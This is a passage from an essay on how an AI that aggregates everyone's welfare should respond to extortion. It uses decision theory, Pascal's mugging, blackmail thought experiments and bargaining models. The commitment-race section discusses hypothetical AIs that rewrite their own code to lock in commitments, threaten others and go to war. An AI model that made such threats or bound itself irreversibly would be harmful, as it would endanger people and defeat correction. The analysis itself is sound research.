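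Anyone who makes this threat would have to give up their own 1% chance of winning to carry it out. When the vote comes, they would do better to vote for what they want, so rational delegates who know this should ignore the threat. This may be why the note quoted in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* attributes the baseline's danger to agents who actually have destructive wishes, rather than to agents who express them as a negotiating tactic.

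Delegates who can make binding agreements could get around this problem. Newberry and Ord want delegates to trade votes and make deals, which are only useful if the other delegates can rely on them. But whatever makes a deal binding can also make a threat binding. A delegate could promise an accomplice a large payment if the delegate ever failed to vote for hell after its demand was refused. A designer would need a way to tell such agreements apart from compromises, in order to enforce only the compromises.

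Limiting the options might be easier. Newberry and Ord suggest choosing the motions by common sense rather than including every possible one, and a delegate can't threaten to vote for a terrible outcome that isn't among the motions. Schelling described a similar defence in trade talks. If negotiators have authority to discuss only tariffs on cheese and cars, the other side can't easily threaten them with a punitive tariff on something else. But the agenda may be hard to keep that short when an aggregator decides the whole future.

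A designer could instead tell each delegate to treat any outcome worse than the baseline as equal to the baseline. Threatening the other delegates with hell would then have no effect. But they would also have no reason to avoid a real hell if the alternative was slightly below the baseline.

### Pascal's mugging

Schelling thought a threat could be too large only if its size made it hard to believe. In the torture case, the aggregator gives in if the expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by its probability, exceeds 400 units. If the threatener names a harm a thousand times greater and the threat becomes a tenth as believable, the expected harm rises a hundredfold. The larger threat is therefore more effective, even though it is less believable.

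Yudkowsky's 2007 post takes this to an extreme. The mugger claims to have magic powers from outside our universe and threatens to kill $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3$ people. This notation can express an enormous number in a few symbols. With one arrow, $3\uparrow3$ is 27, and with two, $3\uparrow\uparrow3$ is $3^{27}$, or about 7.6 trillion. With three arrows, the number is already a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes.

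Yudkowsky assumes that the target follows Solomonoff induction, a formal version of the principle that simpler explanations are more probable. Every extra binary digit in the shortest program that describes a hypothesis halves its probability. The magic powers take many digits to describe, which makes them very improbable, but the number of victims takes very few. By adding arrows, the mugger can increase the harm much faster than the probability falls. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to reason this way would hand over the money, even though most people would laugh at the mugger.

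*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue and replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal, and offers to return the next day with more money. Pascal becomes more sceptical as the offer grows, since the mugger probably doesn't have 20,000 livres. The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can produce any finite reward. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has such powers and will keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet.

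The problem can arise without magic. The mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* relies instead on research into existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

Pascal could reply that there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, but in Bostrom's dialogue he says that his utility function has no such bound. If an aggregator treated no outcome as worse than a loss of a billion units, it would refuse to give up 400 units whenever the probability was below 0.00004%, however many victims the mugger named. This solves the extreme case but is hard to reconcile with counting every mind, because near the limit, torturing another million people would make almost no difference to the aggregator. Bounding each mind's utility, as the zero-to-one scale does, isn't enough to limit the total, because a threatener can create any number of victims.

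Another reply is to give larger threats a lower probability. To protect the aggregator, the probability must fall at least in proportion to the harm. Yudkowsky considers penalising hypotheses that require a great deal of computation, but calls this a "hack" and asks whether it is true. The penalty would also count against distant galaxies, since painting lights on a backdrop would take less computation. One commenter on the post gives a more ordinary reason for doubt, which is that a liar can name any figure once the number is too big for anyone to check. This seems right and supports some penalty, but it doesn't show that the probability must fall as fast as the harm grows.

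Another commenter argues that the probabilities might cancel out, because the mugger could just as easily kill people after receiving the money. The reply, which is convincing for ordinary extortion, is that people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

An aggregator could also ignore tiny probabilities altogether. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* describes someone accepting one deal every second for 60 years, each with a probability of $10^{-21}$ of creating $10^{100}$ happy lives. After about 1.9 billion deals, the probability that none has paid off is still 0.999999999998, so it seems odd to rely on an average that the person will almost certainly never see. A 0.04% chance is very different, because an aggregator that refused 2,500 independent threats, each with that chance of leading to torture, would have a 63% chance of causing at least one torture.

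Both replies therefore help against muggers who claim magical powers but do little against the original torture threat, which involves a large but finite harm and a probability that a sensible person might assign.

### Jim and the captain

A threatener can also demand that the target do something wrong, rather than hand over resources. Bernard Williams describes a related case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim kills one. If Jim refuses, all twenty will be killed. This is closer to an offer than a threat, because the soldiers had planned the killings before Jim arrived, but a threatener could create the same choice deliberately.

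Williams thinks utilitarians must find it obvious that Jim should shoot. They are committed to what he calls negative responsibility, the view that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Williams allows that shooting may be right, but denies that this is obvious. He thinks each of us is especially responsible for our own actions. If Jim refuses, Pedro still acts on his own intentions, and the captain would be lying if he said Jim had left him no alternative.

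Someone who accepted an absolute ban on killing would be harder to exploit in this way. Suppose a criminal wants a rival dead and threatens to kill twenty people unless Jim kills the rival. If Jim minimises expected deaths, he agrees once he thinks the chance that the criminal will carry out the threat exceeds 5%. If Jim would never kill an innocent person, and the criminal knows this, the threat is pointless. Williams also describes people who consider some situations too monstrous for moral calculation to apply. Threatening more victims would not change such a person's mind. But if Jim would break the ban to save a million lives, the criminal could still exploit him with a large enough threat.

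This protection depends on what Jim would do, not on who deserves the blame. Mason (2015) argues in *Consequentialism and Moral Responsibility* that a consequentialist can excuse Jim. In Mason's view, Pedro has arranged the reasons so that Jim's action is not fully his own, and refusing would be unreasonable but not wrong. This may be a fair way to judge Jim, but it wouldn't deter a threatener. This kind of coercion works because agreeing is overwhelmingly reasonable, and on Mason's account it still is.

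A ban on wrongdoing also doesn't cover most ransoms. Handing over money one is entitled to spend is not usually wrong in the way killing is, so someone who accepts the ban may still want to pay to save a stranger. The table shows when different people would pay if the 1,000 units came from their own resources.

| Whose welfare the target counts | Pays if the chance of torture exceeds |
|---|---|
| Only their own | Never pays |
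| Their own fully, everyone else's at a hundredth | 9.9% |
| Everyone's except the threatener's | 0.1% |
| Everyone's equally | 0.04% |

Most people probably fall somewhere between the first row and the third. A threat must be far more credible to sway the person in the second row than to sway the aggregator, but a threatener could make up for this by taking more victims or a victim whom that person loves.

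## Is it rational to refuse a threat that may be carried out?

The targets considered so far wait until a threat arrives, then compare the cost of paying with the expected harm. A target known for refusing every threat might receive far fewer of them, and could do better over time than one that pays whenever the comparison favors it. But this reputation deters threateners only if the target really would refuse, and if a threat arrives anyway, refusing may get a stranger tortured for nothing.

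### Three decision theories

Whether the target should still refuse at that point depends partly on which theory of rational choice is right. Under all three relevant theories, an agent should maximise expected utility, but the theories differ on what it should hold fixed when it compares its options.

- Causal decision theory (CDT) compares the effects of each act. It treats anything the act can't cause, such as what other people have already done, as fixed.
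- Evidential decision theory (EDT) compares acts as pieces of news. The best act is the one the agent would be gladdest to learn that it had chosen.
- Functional decision theory (FDT) compares the possible outputs of the agent's decision procedure. If somebody else runs the same procedure or predicts it accurately, their behaviour is assumed to vary with the agent's.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the difference with Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has filled the opaque box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. An agent following CDT takes both boxes, because their contents are already fixed. An agent following EDT takes only the opaque box, because people who do so get $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for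 those who take both.

An FDT agent also takes one box, but for a different reason. Two working calculators must give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. In the same way, an accurate forecast of a decision must match the decision, even if the forecast came first.

### Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the three theories to a case called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that, once started, can't be stopped and will publish the information unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are perfect. The target then learns by letter that the program is running.

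An agent who follows CDT pays, because the program is already running and the only choice left is between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. An agent who follows EDT also pays, because once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence of a much smaller loss. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she can safely blackmail anyone who follows either theory.

Under FDT, the target should refuse to pay even after receiving the letter. If the target's decision procedure leads to paying, the blackmailer starts the program and the target loses $1,000. If it leads to refusing, she foresees this and never starts the program, so the target loses nothing.

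A perfect predictor never sends the letter to someone who would refuse, so refusers lose nothing. Suppose instead that 0.09% of the time she wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay. Out of 10,000 people who always refuse, nine will receive the letter and lose $1 million each, or $9 million altogether. Another 10,000 people who always pay will lose $1,000 each, or $10 million altogether, so FDT recommends refusing. The two groups lose the same amount at an error rate of 0.1%, which is the payment divided by the harm. At 0.11%, the refusers would lose $11 million, and FDT would recommend paying.

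### XOR Blackmail

In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares discuss a stranger case called XOR Blackmail ("XOR" is a logician's term for "exactly one of the two"). A homeowner has heard a rumour that the house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how the homeowner would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house has no termites and the homeowner will pay, or the house has termites and the homeowner won't pay. The letter explains this rule.

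EDT recommends paying because, given that the letter has arrived, paying means that there are no termites and refusing means that there are. CDT recommends refusing because paying doesn't remove termites, so it wastes $1,000 whether or not the house has them. FDT also recommends refusing, since the homeowner's decision procedure affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites.

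Suppose that 100 of 1,000 houses have termites, regardless of whether the owners would pay. If all the owners are payers, the predictor writes to the 900 whose houses are sound and collects $900,000. If they are all refusers, she writes to the 100 whose houses are infested and collects nothing.

XOR Blackmail isn't a true threat, because the predictor doesn't intend to harm anyone, and neither paying nor being someone who would refuse has any effect on the damage. Paying only gives the homeowner evidence that the house is undamaged. In Mechanical Blackmail, by contrast, either paying or being someone who would refuse prevents the harm.

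An aggregator that followed EDT would be especially willing to pay for such news, because it cares about suffering anywhere. The predictor could use news about a famine on another continent instead of termites, and charge far more than $1,000.

### The best policy and the best act

Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that functional decision theory (FDT) gives "insane" advice about blackmail. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well, but not infallibly. The victim is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter future blackmail. FDT says to refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this is irrelevant, since the victim has already been blackmailed and can no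 longer choose to avoid it. In his view, it may be good to be the sort of person who refuses, but it doesn't follow that refusing is the best thing to do now.

Applied to the 10,000 refusers, Schwarz's question is what the nine who got the letter should do. Each could save $999,000 by paying. FDT's defenders also consider the other 9,991, who were left alone because they would have refused. One commenter on Schwarz's post argues that unlucky refusers are too rare to cancel out this advantage, and that with a perfect predictor they could not exist.

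A later commenter quotes another defence, that the person reading the letter might be a hypothetical version of the victim in the blackmailer's forecast. By refusing, the hypothetical victim would save the real one. Schwarz answers that people can be sure they are real, and that nothing they do could make them hypothetical.

The two sides also measure success differently. Schwarz admits that selfish people who follow FDT often do better on average than selfish people who follow CDT, but he prefers to compare the theories across a wide range of situations, however those situations came about. By that measure, CDT does better in the blackmail case, since anyone who has already received the letter is better off paying. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare average outcomes. They think it would be strange if parents had to hide decision theory textbooks from their children for fear that learning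 the correct theory would make the children worse off.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes a measure of this second kind, in which a whole population follows one theory and the theory is judged by how well its members do. This makes the comparison more precise, but it won't persuade anyone who, like Schwarz, doubts that a population's average success is the right test. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends CDT, arguing that it gives the right answer even in Newcomb's problem.

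Followers of FDT don't always do better on average either. In another of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant staying childless, the son would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Under FDT, he should therefore have the child, and he ends up much worse off than a follower of CDT, who stays childless.

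### Committing in advance

The theories disagree much less about what to do before a threat arrives. A CDT follower who expects Mechanical Blackmail would want to make a binding commitment to refuse, because this would cause the blackmailer to leave them alone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that followers of CDT and EDT would even pay for the chance to make such a commitment.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, agrees that it can be rational to bind oneself in advance, but denies that this makes the later act a rational choice. In Schwarz's view, people who have bound themselves no longer decide anything when the time comes, because they carry out their earlier plan automatically.

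This suggests a middle position, that we can learn about commitment from Mechanical Blackmail but it doesn't settle which act is rational once a threat has arrived. On any of the three theories, it can then be rational to become someone who refuses threats. That may be enough for the designer of an aggregator, who chooses the policy before anyone makes a threat.

Schwarz suggests that we could also build an agent that refuses by giving it different preferences. A proud person who would rather be ruined than submit to a blackmailer has a reason to refuse even under CDT. This works less well for an aggregator, which would refuse in the torture case only if its pride outweighed a million units of a stranger's suffering. It would then no longer be choosing only by what other minds want.

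The middle position still leaves some practical differences. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that commitments take foresight and can take resources. A follower of CDT who hasn't made one by the time the blackmailer makes her prediction will pay, whereas a follower of FDT needs no preparation. Someone could try to avoid this problem by committing now to refuse all future threats.

Schwarz warns that such general commitments can backfire, with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. A demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes this time, but people committed to taking one box in the original leave with $1,000, and the others with $1,001,000. One commenter replies that in real life, predictably trustworthy people are often rewarded and hardly ever punished in this way. That seems right, but it means the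 value of a commitment depends on which situations are common. A commitment to refuse threats is valuable only if it would deter most threateners.

### How much must refusal deter?

In the torture case, paying is a net loss of 400 units to the aggregator, and the torture would be a loss of 1,000,000. Suppose that threateners carry out half of the threats that a target refuses, and that paying always prevents the torture. A known payer who receives $n$ threats loses $400n$ units. A known refuser who receives $m$ threats expects to lose $500{,}000m$. Refusing is therefore better only if

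$$500{,}000\,m < 400\,n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{m}{n} < \frac{400}{500{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}250}.$$

Refusing loses less than paying only if the refuser receives fewer than one threat for every 1,250 that the payer receives, which means refusal must deter more than 99.92% of threats. If it deterred 99%, the refuser would still lose 5,000 units for every 400 that the payer lost.

The more often threateners carry out their threats, the more refusal has to deter:

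| Share of refused threats carried out | Share of threats that refusal must deter |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99.96% |
| 50% | 99.92% |
| 1% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 60% |
| 0.04% | 0% |

The last row matches the earlier rule for deciding case by case. That rule ignores deterrence, so it is correct only if refusing wouldn't deter anyone.

Refusing larger threats is worthwhile only if it deters even more of them. If the torture would do ten million units of harm and threateners still carried out half their threats, refusal would have to prevent all but one in every 12,500 threats. Refusing only small threats wouldn't help, because threateners would make larger ones.

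These figures may make refusal look worse than it is, because they assume that threateners demand the same amount from everyone. Threateners can demand far more from a known payer, which would accept a net loss of almost 500,000 units when the chance of torture is 50%. If demands rose until each payment was a net loss of 250,000 units, refusing would be better as long as it deterred more than half of all threats.

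An aggregator known to give in to threats also attracts opportunists. Suppose ten people will threaten it whatever its policy is. If it refuses, it expects to lose five million units. If it gives in, it loses 4,000 units to those ten and another 400 to each opportunist. Refusing is better if giving in would attract more than 12,490 opportunists. An aggregator that counts every mind could face that many if anyone with a computer could create a victim.

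The aggregator could also refuse threats at random, just often enough to make them unprofitable. Like outright refusal, this deters only threateners who take the target's policy into account.

### Can threateners predict the target?

Suppose each threatener forecasts the aggregator's response with 99% accuracy, like the predictor in Newcomb's problem, and makes a threat only if it expects to succeed. An aggregator that gives in then loses an average of 396 units per threatener. One that refuses is threatened only 1% of the time but still loses an average of 5,000. Even FDT therefore recommends giving in, as do CDT and EDT once the threat has arrived. The theories disagree only if the forecasts are more than about 99.92% accurate. Human threateners rarely predict anyone that accurately, so for large harms the choice of decision theory may matter less than the debate about blackmail suggests.

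A threat can be worth making even if the aggregator will probably refuse. As before, a threatener loses 50 units by carrying out the torture and gains 600 if the aggregator gives in. If it carries out half of the threats that are refused, it loses 25 units per refusal on average, so making a threat is worthwhile if the chance that the aggregator gives in is above 4%. To deter threateners, the aggregator must convince them that it will almost certainly refuse, even though they know it cares about their victims. It could do this by refusing a few threats, but each refusal would lead to an average loss of 500,000 units.

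A machine might do better by letting others read its program. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a 2004 proposal by Moshe Tennenholtz in which agents commit to their source code and inspect each other's before they interact. The method is less reliable if agents can't inspect all of the code or if somebody can change it afterwards. An aggregator that answers to the public would be open to such changes, because its owners might sincerely promise never to give in to threats and then come under enormous pressure to rewrite the rule once the first victim is named in the news.

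Under FDT, it also matters whether a forecast depends on the target's decision procedure. Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed follower of FDT should then take both boxes too, since the predictor would have made the same forecast whatever the procedure recommended. Similarly, a threatener might assume that anyone who counts everyone's welfare will give in. Refusing would then have no effect on whether the threatener makes the threat, so FDT would recommend paying in the torture case.

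Many forecasts lie between a stereotype and an accurate model. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that FDT needs a theory of when two procedures are similar enough for one to depend on the other, and that nobody has one yet. Until someone does, we can't use FDT to work out exactly how much a refusal would influence a threatener who is acting on a hunch.

### Commitment races

Some threateners ignore the target's policy because they are angry or confused, and others may do so on purpose. If the aggregator gives in to threats that don't depend on its policy, a clever threatener has a reason to make that kind of threat, for example by committing to it irreversibly without first finding out how the aggregator would respond.

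*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what happens when both sides reason this way. It considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation arose, even if someone else's bad behaviour caused it. It calls these agents both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, but give in to credible threats themselves unless they are worried enough about their reputation.

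When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can often control the other. Schelling's speeding driver wins the game of Chicken this way, and visibly throwing away the steering wheel would work just as well. Being first depends on what each agent knows rather than on clock time, because agents respond only to commitments they have learned about. A driver who threw away the wheel with both eyes shut could not be swayed by anything the other driver did. Each side therefore gains by committing before it learns about the other, but if both do so, they crash.

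In the torture case, if only the aggregator has committed to refusing, the threatener learns this and goes away. If only the threatener has committed to punishing a refusal, the aggregator loses 400 units and the threatener gains 600. If both have committed, the torture goes ahead, the aggregator loses a million units, and the threatener loses 50.

The threatener loses much less than the aggregator if both commit. It does better by committing blindly than by making no threat if there is more than about an 8% chance that the aggregator hasn't committed. The aggregator should commit only if fewer than one in 2,500 threateners commit blindly, assuming that all the others would threaten it if it didn't. The race to commit therefore favours whichever side cares less about the damage, which puts the aggregator at a disadvantage because it counts the harm to every mind.

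Agents can also clash while trying to be fair. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies heavily, but they define bullying differently. One objects to anybody who demands more than they would get under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When the two AIs meet many years later, they go to war.

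The gap between their standards could be small. Suppose Ann and Bob must divide 100 units and will get nothing if they can't agree. Every unit is worth the same to Ann, but Bob's utility is the square root of his share, so each extra unit is worth less to him than the last. The Nash solution gives Ann 66.7 units, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Bob 38.2. If each is committed to the standard that gives them more, both get nothing, even though their demands exceed the total by only 4.9 units.

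Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who foresee this problem may make bad commitments, because the race pushes them to commit early, when they know less and have had less time to think. People seldom make devastating threats or fight ruinous wars, but the same may not be true of AIs. People can't bind themselves for life on a whim, while an AI might be able to do so by altering its own code. An AI might also be harder to retaliate against, and its reputation might matter less to it. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is serious, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on it.

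### Ways out of the race

Following FDT doesn't remove the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of the theory in which an agent chooses a whole policy in advance. But the agent still has to choose that policy based on its initial beliefs, and its opponent may be choosing one too. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni argues that planning for every contingency prevents some foolish commitments, but that agents still have an incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on each other.

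Conditional commitments work well in some games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that no one-sided, unconditional promise solves this. Cooperation can become stable if each player commits to cooperating on condition that the other does, but the players must reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

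This is less helpful against extortion. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can see that mutual cooperation is better for each of them than mutual defection. A threatener and a target both want to avoid a pointless torture, but they disagree about whether it is better for the target to give in or for the threatener to back down. DiGiovanni argues more generally that solving problems of cooperation doesn't necessarily solve problems of bargaining, and sees no strong reason to expect AIs to adopt procedures similar enough to make their demands compatible.

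Repeated dealings may help more. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) studies two players who can pay to commit to demanding a particular share of a surplus. If their demands are incompatible, they lose the surplus. When they play only once, any player who commits demands the whole surplus. When they play repeatedly, and each agreement becomes the starting point for the next negotiation, there are equilibria where they commit to fair shares almost every time. These equilibria require patient players and low commitment costs. They are more likely to help business partners than an aggregator that hears from a stranger once.

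Another possibility is a waiting period before commitments become binding, so that both sides could notice a clash and withdraw. But each side would then have a reason to commit somewhere without a waiting period, so the rule would work only if nearly everybody used the same system and no threatener could avoid it.

DiGiovanni still expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but argues that the usual reasons for confidence are weak. Problems with one proposed solution support this caution. In April 2025, the post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* claimed that a superintelligent AI could resist pressure from an opponent by not simulating the opponent until after making its own commitment. Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between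 two commitments from turning into a disaster. That could save Ann and Bob, whose demands are less than five units apart. It would not help when a threatener has committed to torture after any refusal and the aggregator has committed never to pay.

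## How can a threat be told apart from an offer, and what is a fair response?

An aggregator that refuses every threat must still be able to trade. Suppose someone can cure a disease that will otherwise cause a million units of suffering, and asks for 600 units in return. The aggregator should obviously accept. But the torturer's demand has the same form, since a million units of suffering will follow unless the aggregator hands over 600. To tell the two apart, the aggregator needs a baseline, which is what would have happened if nobody had made the proposal. Curing the disease would make things better than that baseline, and carrying out the torture would make them worse.

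### Nozick's test

The philosopher Robert Nozick based his 1969 account of coercion on this comparison. Roughly, one person coerces another if the first makes a threat and the second complies partly to avoid the threatened consequence. A proposal is a threat if it makes refusing worse for the recipient than it would have been in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if it makes complying better.

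"Expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires, and these sometimes differ. In one of Nozick's cases, an owner beats a slave every day, then promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what the slave predicts, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick compares the proposal with whichever of these two courses of events the recipient would prefer, which makes it a threat.

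The test is harder to apply to someone who withholds help. If a passer-by will pull a drowning child out of a pond only for $1,000, we call the demand extortion because we think people ought to rescue children for nothing. A baker who won't hand over bread without payment is making an ordinary offer, although selling bread to a starving family at a high price may seem closer to the pond case. When firefighters go on strike, the city and the union can each accuse the other of blackmail, because they disagree about what the firefighters were owed. An aggregator can't settle that disagreement by adding up preferences, because even if taxpayers outnumber firefighters, that doesn't tell us what a fair wage is.

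An aggregator that only adds up satisfied preferences may not recognize a successful threat as a wrong. In *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, White imagines that Green warns Brown to stay out of Malibu or be sorry, and Brown stays away. Most people think Green has done something objectionable, although she hasn't hurt Brown and now won't need to. The aggregator would record Brown's lost trips and Green's satisfaction, and might conclude that things had gone well.

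### What would the other side have done anyway?

Decision theorists have looked for a test that doesn't depend on morality. In an online forum debate about the meaning of "blackmail", one participant suggested asking what the other party would do if it thought the target couldn't respond to incentives. Under this test, a torturer who would lose 50 units by carrying out the torture is making a threat, while a sadist who would gain 100 units from it is making an offer, even though the act is horrible.

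This test gives some odd results. A kind passer-by who would have saved the child anyway makes a threat by asking for $1,000, while a machine that cares only about paperclips makes an honest offer by asking for the same amount. Railway companies in the nineteenth century reportedly put uncomfortable benches in third-class carriages so that more passengers would pay for second class. By this test that was a threat, although few people would call it extortion.

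The test is also easy to exploit. If an aggregator makes concessions to people who sincerely want to torture and refuses everyone else, threateners gain by becoming cruel or building cruel minds. The participant who proposed the test saw this problem and suggested moving the baseline further back, to what the party would have wanted if it had never expected anyone to respond to incentives. This would expose a mind recently built to love torture. But the aggregator would need the mind's history, and it would treat two equally sincere sadists differently depending on how they became sadists.

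Another approach is to ask which behaviour the target wants to encourage. People known to trade benefit by attracting suppliers, while people known to pay blackmailers attract others who dig for their secrets. On this view, the target should refuse any kind of deal if being known to accept it would leave the target worse off. This resembles functional decision theory's case for refusal, and it explains why an aggregator should hesitate to make concessions to even a sincere sadist if others could copy the sadist's tastes. But the approach doesn't always give a clear answer. Paying for rescues would encourage strong swimmers to wait beside ponds, but it might also encourage some of them to push children in.

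The participant who began the debate doubted that any baseline could separate threats from offers. Once a demand has arrived, the participant argued, the world in which it never arrived is no longer possible, so why should that world affect the decision? The participant suggested that "blackmail" may only be a label for proposals we instinctively want to refuse. If so, "don't give in to blackmail" is nearly empty advice, because we already want to refuse them. Others replied that people constantly reason about what would otherwise have happened, and couldn't understand cause and effect without doing so. That seems right, but it leaves open which of the many possible alternatives to use as the baseline.

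### Nash's model of threats

Bargaining theorists can avoid classifying a proposal as a threat or an offer by asking how much each side will get. Nash's original solution took each side's payoff without a deal as a fixed baseline and maximised the product of the two sides' gains over it. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended this to cases where the parties can influence the baseline.

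*Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) describes the extended model as a two-stage game. First, each side independently chooses what it will do if they fail to agree, and the two choices together fix the baseline. Each side then receives what Nash's original solution gives it from that baseline, so it chooses its threat with the final deal in mind.

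Suppose Ann and Bob can work on a project that is worth 5 units to each of them if both take part and nothing otherwise. They can also pay each other, unit for unit. With no threats, the baseline is zero for both and each gets 5. Now give Ann a device that costs her 1 unit to use and takes 6 from Bob. If she threatens to use it, the baseline becomes −1 for her and −6 for Bob. If she ends up with $x$ units, Bob has $10-x$, so the solution maximises

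$$(x+1)(10-x+6).$$

The maximum is at $x = 7.5$, which leaves Bob with 2.5. Each is then 8.5 units better off than if the talks had failed. Ann gets 2.5 units more because she has the device, even though she never uses it.

More generally, if carrying out a threat would hurt the threatener by $c$ and the target by $h$, making it raises the threatener's share by $(h-c)/2$. Ann therefore gains $(6-1)/2 = 2.5$. She would gain nothing from a threat that hurt her more than it hurt Bob, so she wouldn't make it.

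If Bob has the same device, both have a baseline of −7 and they go back to 5 units each. But if building a device takes 2 units, both will build one and finish with 3 units each. Neither can safely go without, because the side that had no device would get only 2.5.

The formula gives an alarming result against an aggregator. Suppose the aggregator can transfer units from other people to the torturer without any being lost. The two sides have no joint project, so all they can gain from a deal is avoiding the harm each would suffer if the talks failed. The torturer would lose 50 units and the victim a million. The torturer's share is half the difference, 999,950, which comes to 499,975 units, far more than the original demand.

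In Nash's model, both sides carry out their threats if they don't agree. In the one-off game it's hard to see why Ann would, since she would lose 1 unit to hurt Bob and gain nothing. Abreu and Pearce offer a reason for cases where the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign binding contracts. They assume a small chance that each side is stubborn by nature. A rational bargainer can imitate a stubborn one by demanding the same share in every round and carrying out the threat until the other side concedes. As the chance of real stubbornness shrinks towards zero, this strategy guarantees almost exactly the share that Nash's model gives. So Ann would demand 7.5 and use the device in every round until Bob gave in. This result supports Nash's numbers for long-running disputes, but it gives little support for them when a stranger makes one demand and disappears.

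### The cooperative-competitive value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, reach the same division by a simpler route. They split each outcome of a two-person game into a part that the players share and a part that they fight over. If an outcome gives Ann $a$ and Bob $b$, then

$$(a,\,b) = \left(\frac{a+b}{2},\,\frac{a+b}{2}\right) + \left(\frac{a-b}{2},\,\frac{b-a}{2}\right).$$

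The first part is a team game, in which both players want the highest average payoff. The second is a zero-sum game, in which one player's lead is the other's deficit. The cooperative-competitive value adds the best result of the team game to what each player can guarantee in the zero-sum game. For Ann, the team game is worth 5. In the zero-sum game she uses the device and gets half her lead of 5, or 2.5, so her total is 7.5, as before. Kalai and Kalai show that when players can pay each other and know each other's payoffs, this value agrees with Nash's threat solution and with several later ones.

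The value works well when nobody is being cruel. In the paper's main example, two hot-dog sellers choose between an airport with 40 customers and a beach with 100. The first makes $1 on each hot dog and the second $2. If they go to the same place, they split the customers. Left to themselves, both would go to the beach and earn $50 and $100. Together they would earn the most, $240, if the first went to the airport and the second to the beach. The value gives them $95 and $145, so the second seller pays the first $55 to stay away from the beach. The baseline here is ordinary competition, which either seller would choose anyway.

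Their formula also accounts for how much a player would lose by carrying out a threat. Suppose two players have 2 units each, and the first can reduce the second to nothing. If the first player would lose nothing by doing so, the formula gives the first player 3 units and the second 1. If the first player would lose more than the 2 units the second would lose, each keeps 2. An older approach, based only on what each player can secure alone, gives 3 and 1 in both cases.

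But the formula doesn't account for who was entitled to what. Kalai and Kalai imagine two neighbours who enjoy the same lawn. Watering it would bring the first neighbour a net benefit of 1 and the second a benefit of 5, and only the first can do it. The value gives each of them 3, so the second must pay the first 2. This may be fair if they own the lawn together, because each would have a reason to break their own sprinkler if the payoffs favoured a neighbour who couldn't water. But Kalai and Kalai admit that if the first neighbour owns the lawn and the second just likes the view, it may seem unfair for the first to demand payment for watering her own grass. The payoffs are identical in both cases, so any difference in fairness has to come from a baseline outside the game.

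### Removing the reward for cruelty

Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* objects that the cooperative-competitive value rewards people for inventing new ways to hurt each other. Under it, anyone who discovers a free action that the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid can collect $500 for not taking it.

Diffractor traces the problem to one of the value's axioms, which says that a player can never lose by gaining another option. In the game of Chicken, a driver whose car was built without a steering wheel can only go straight, so any sensible opponent swerves. If the car has a wheel, the opponent can reasonably expect the driver to swerve sometimes. It may make sense to concede to someone who has no choice, but that is no reason to concede as much to someone who could easily do something else.

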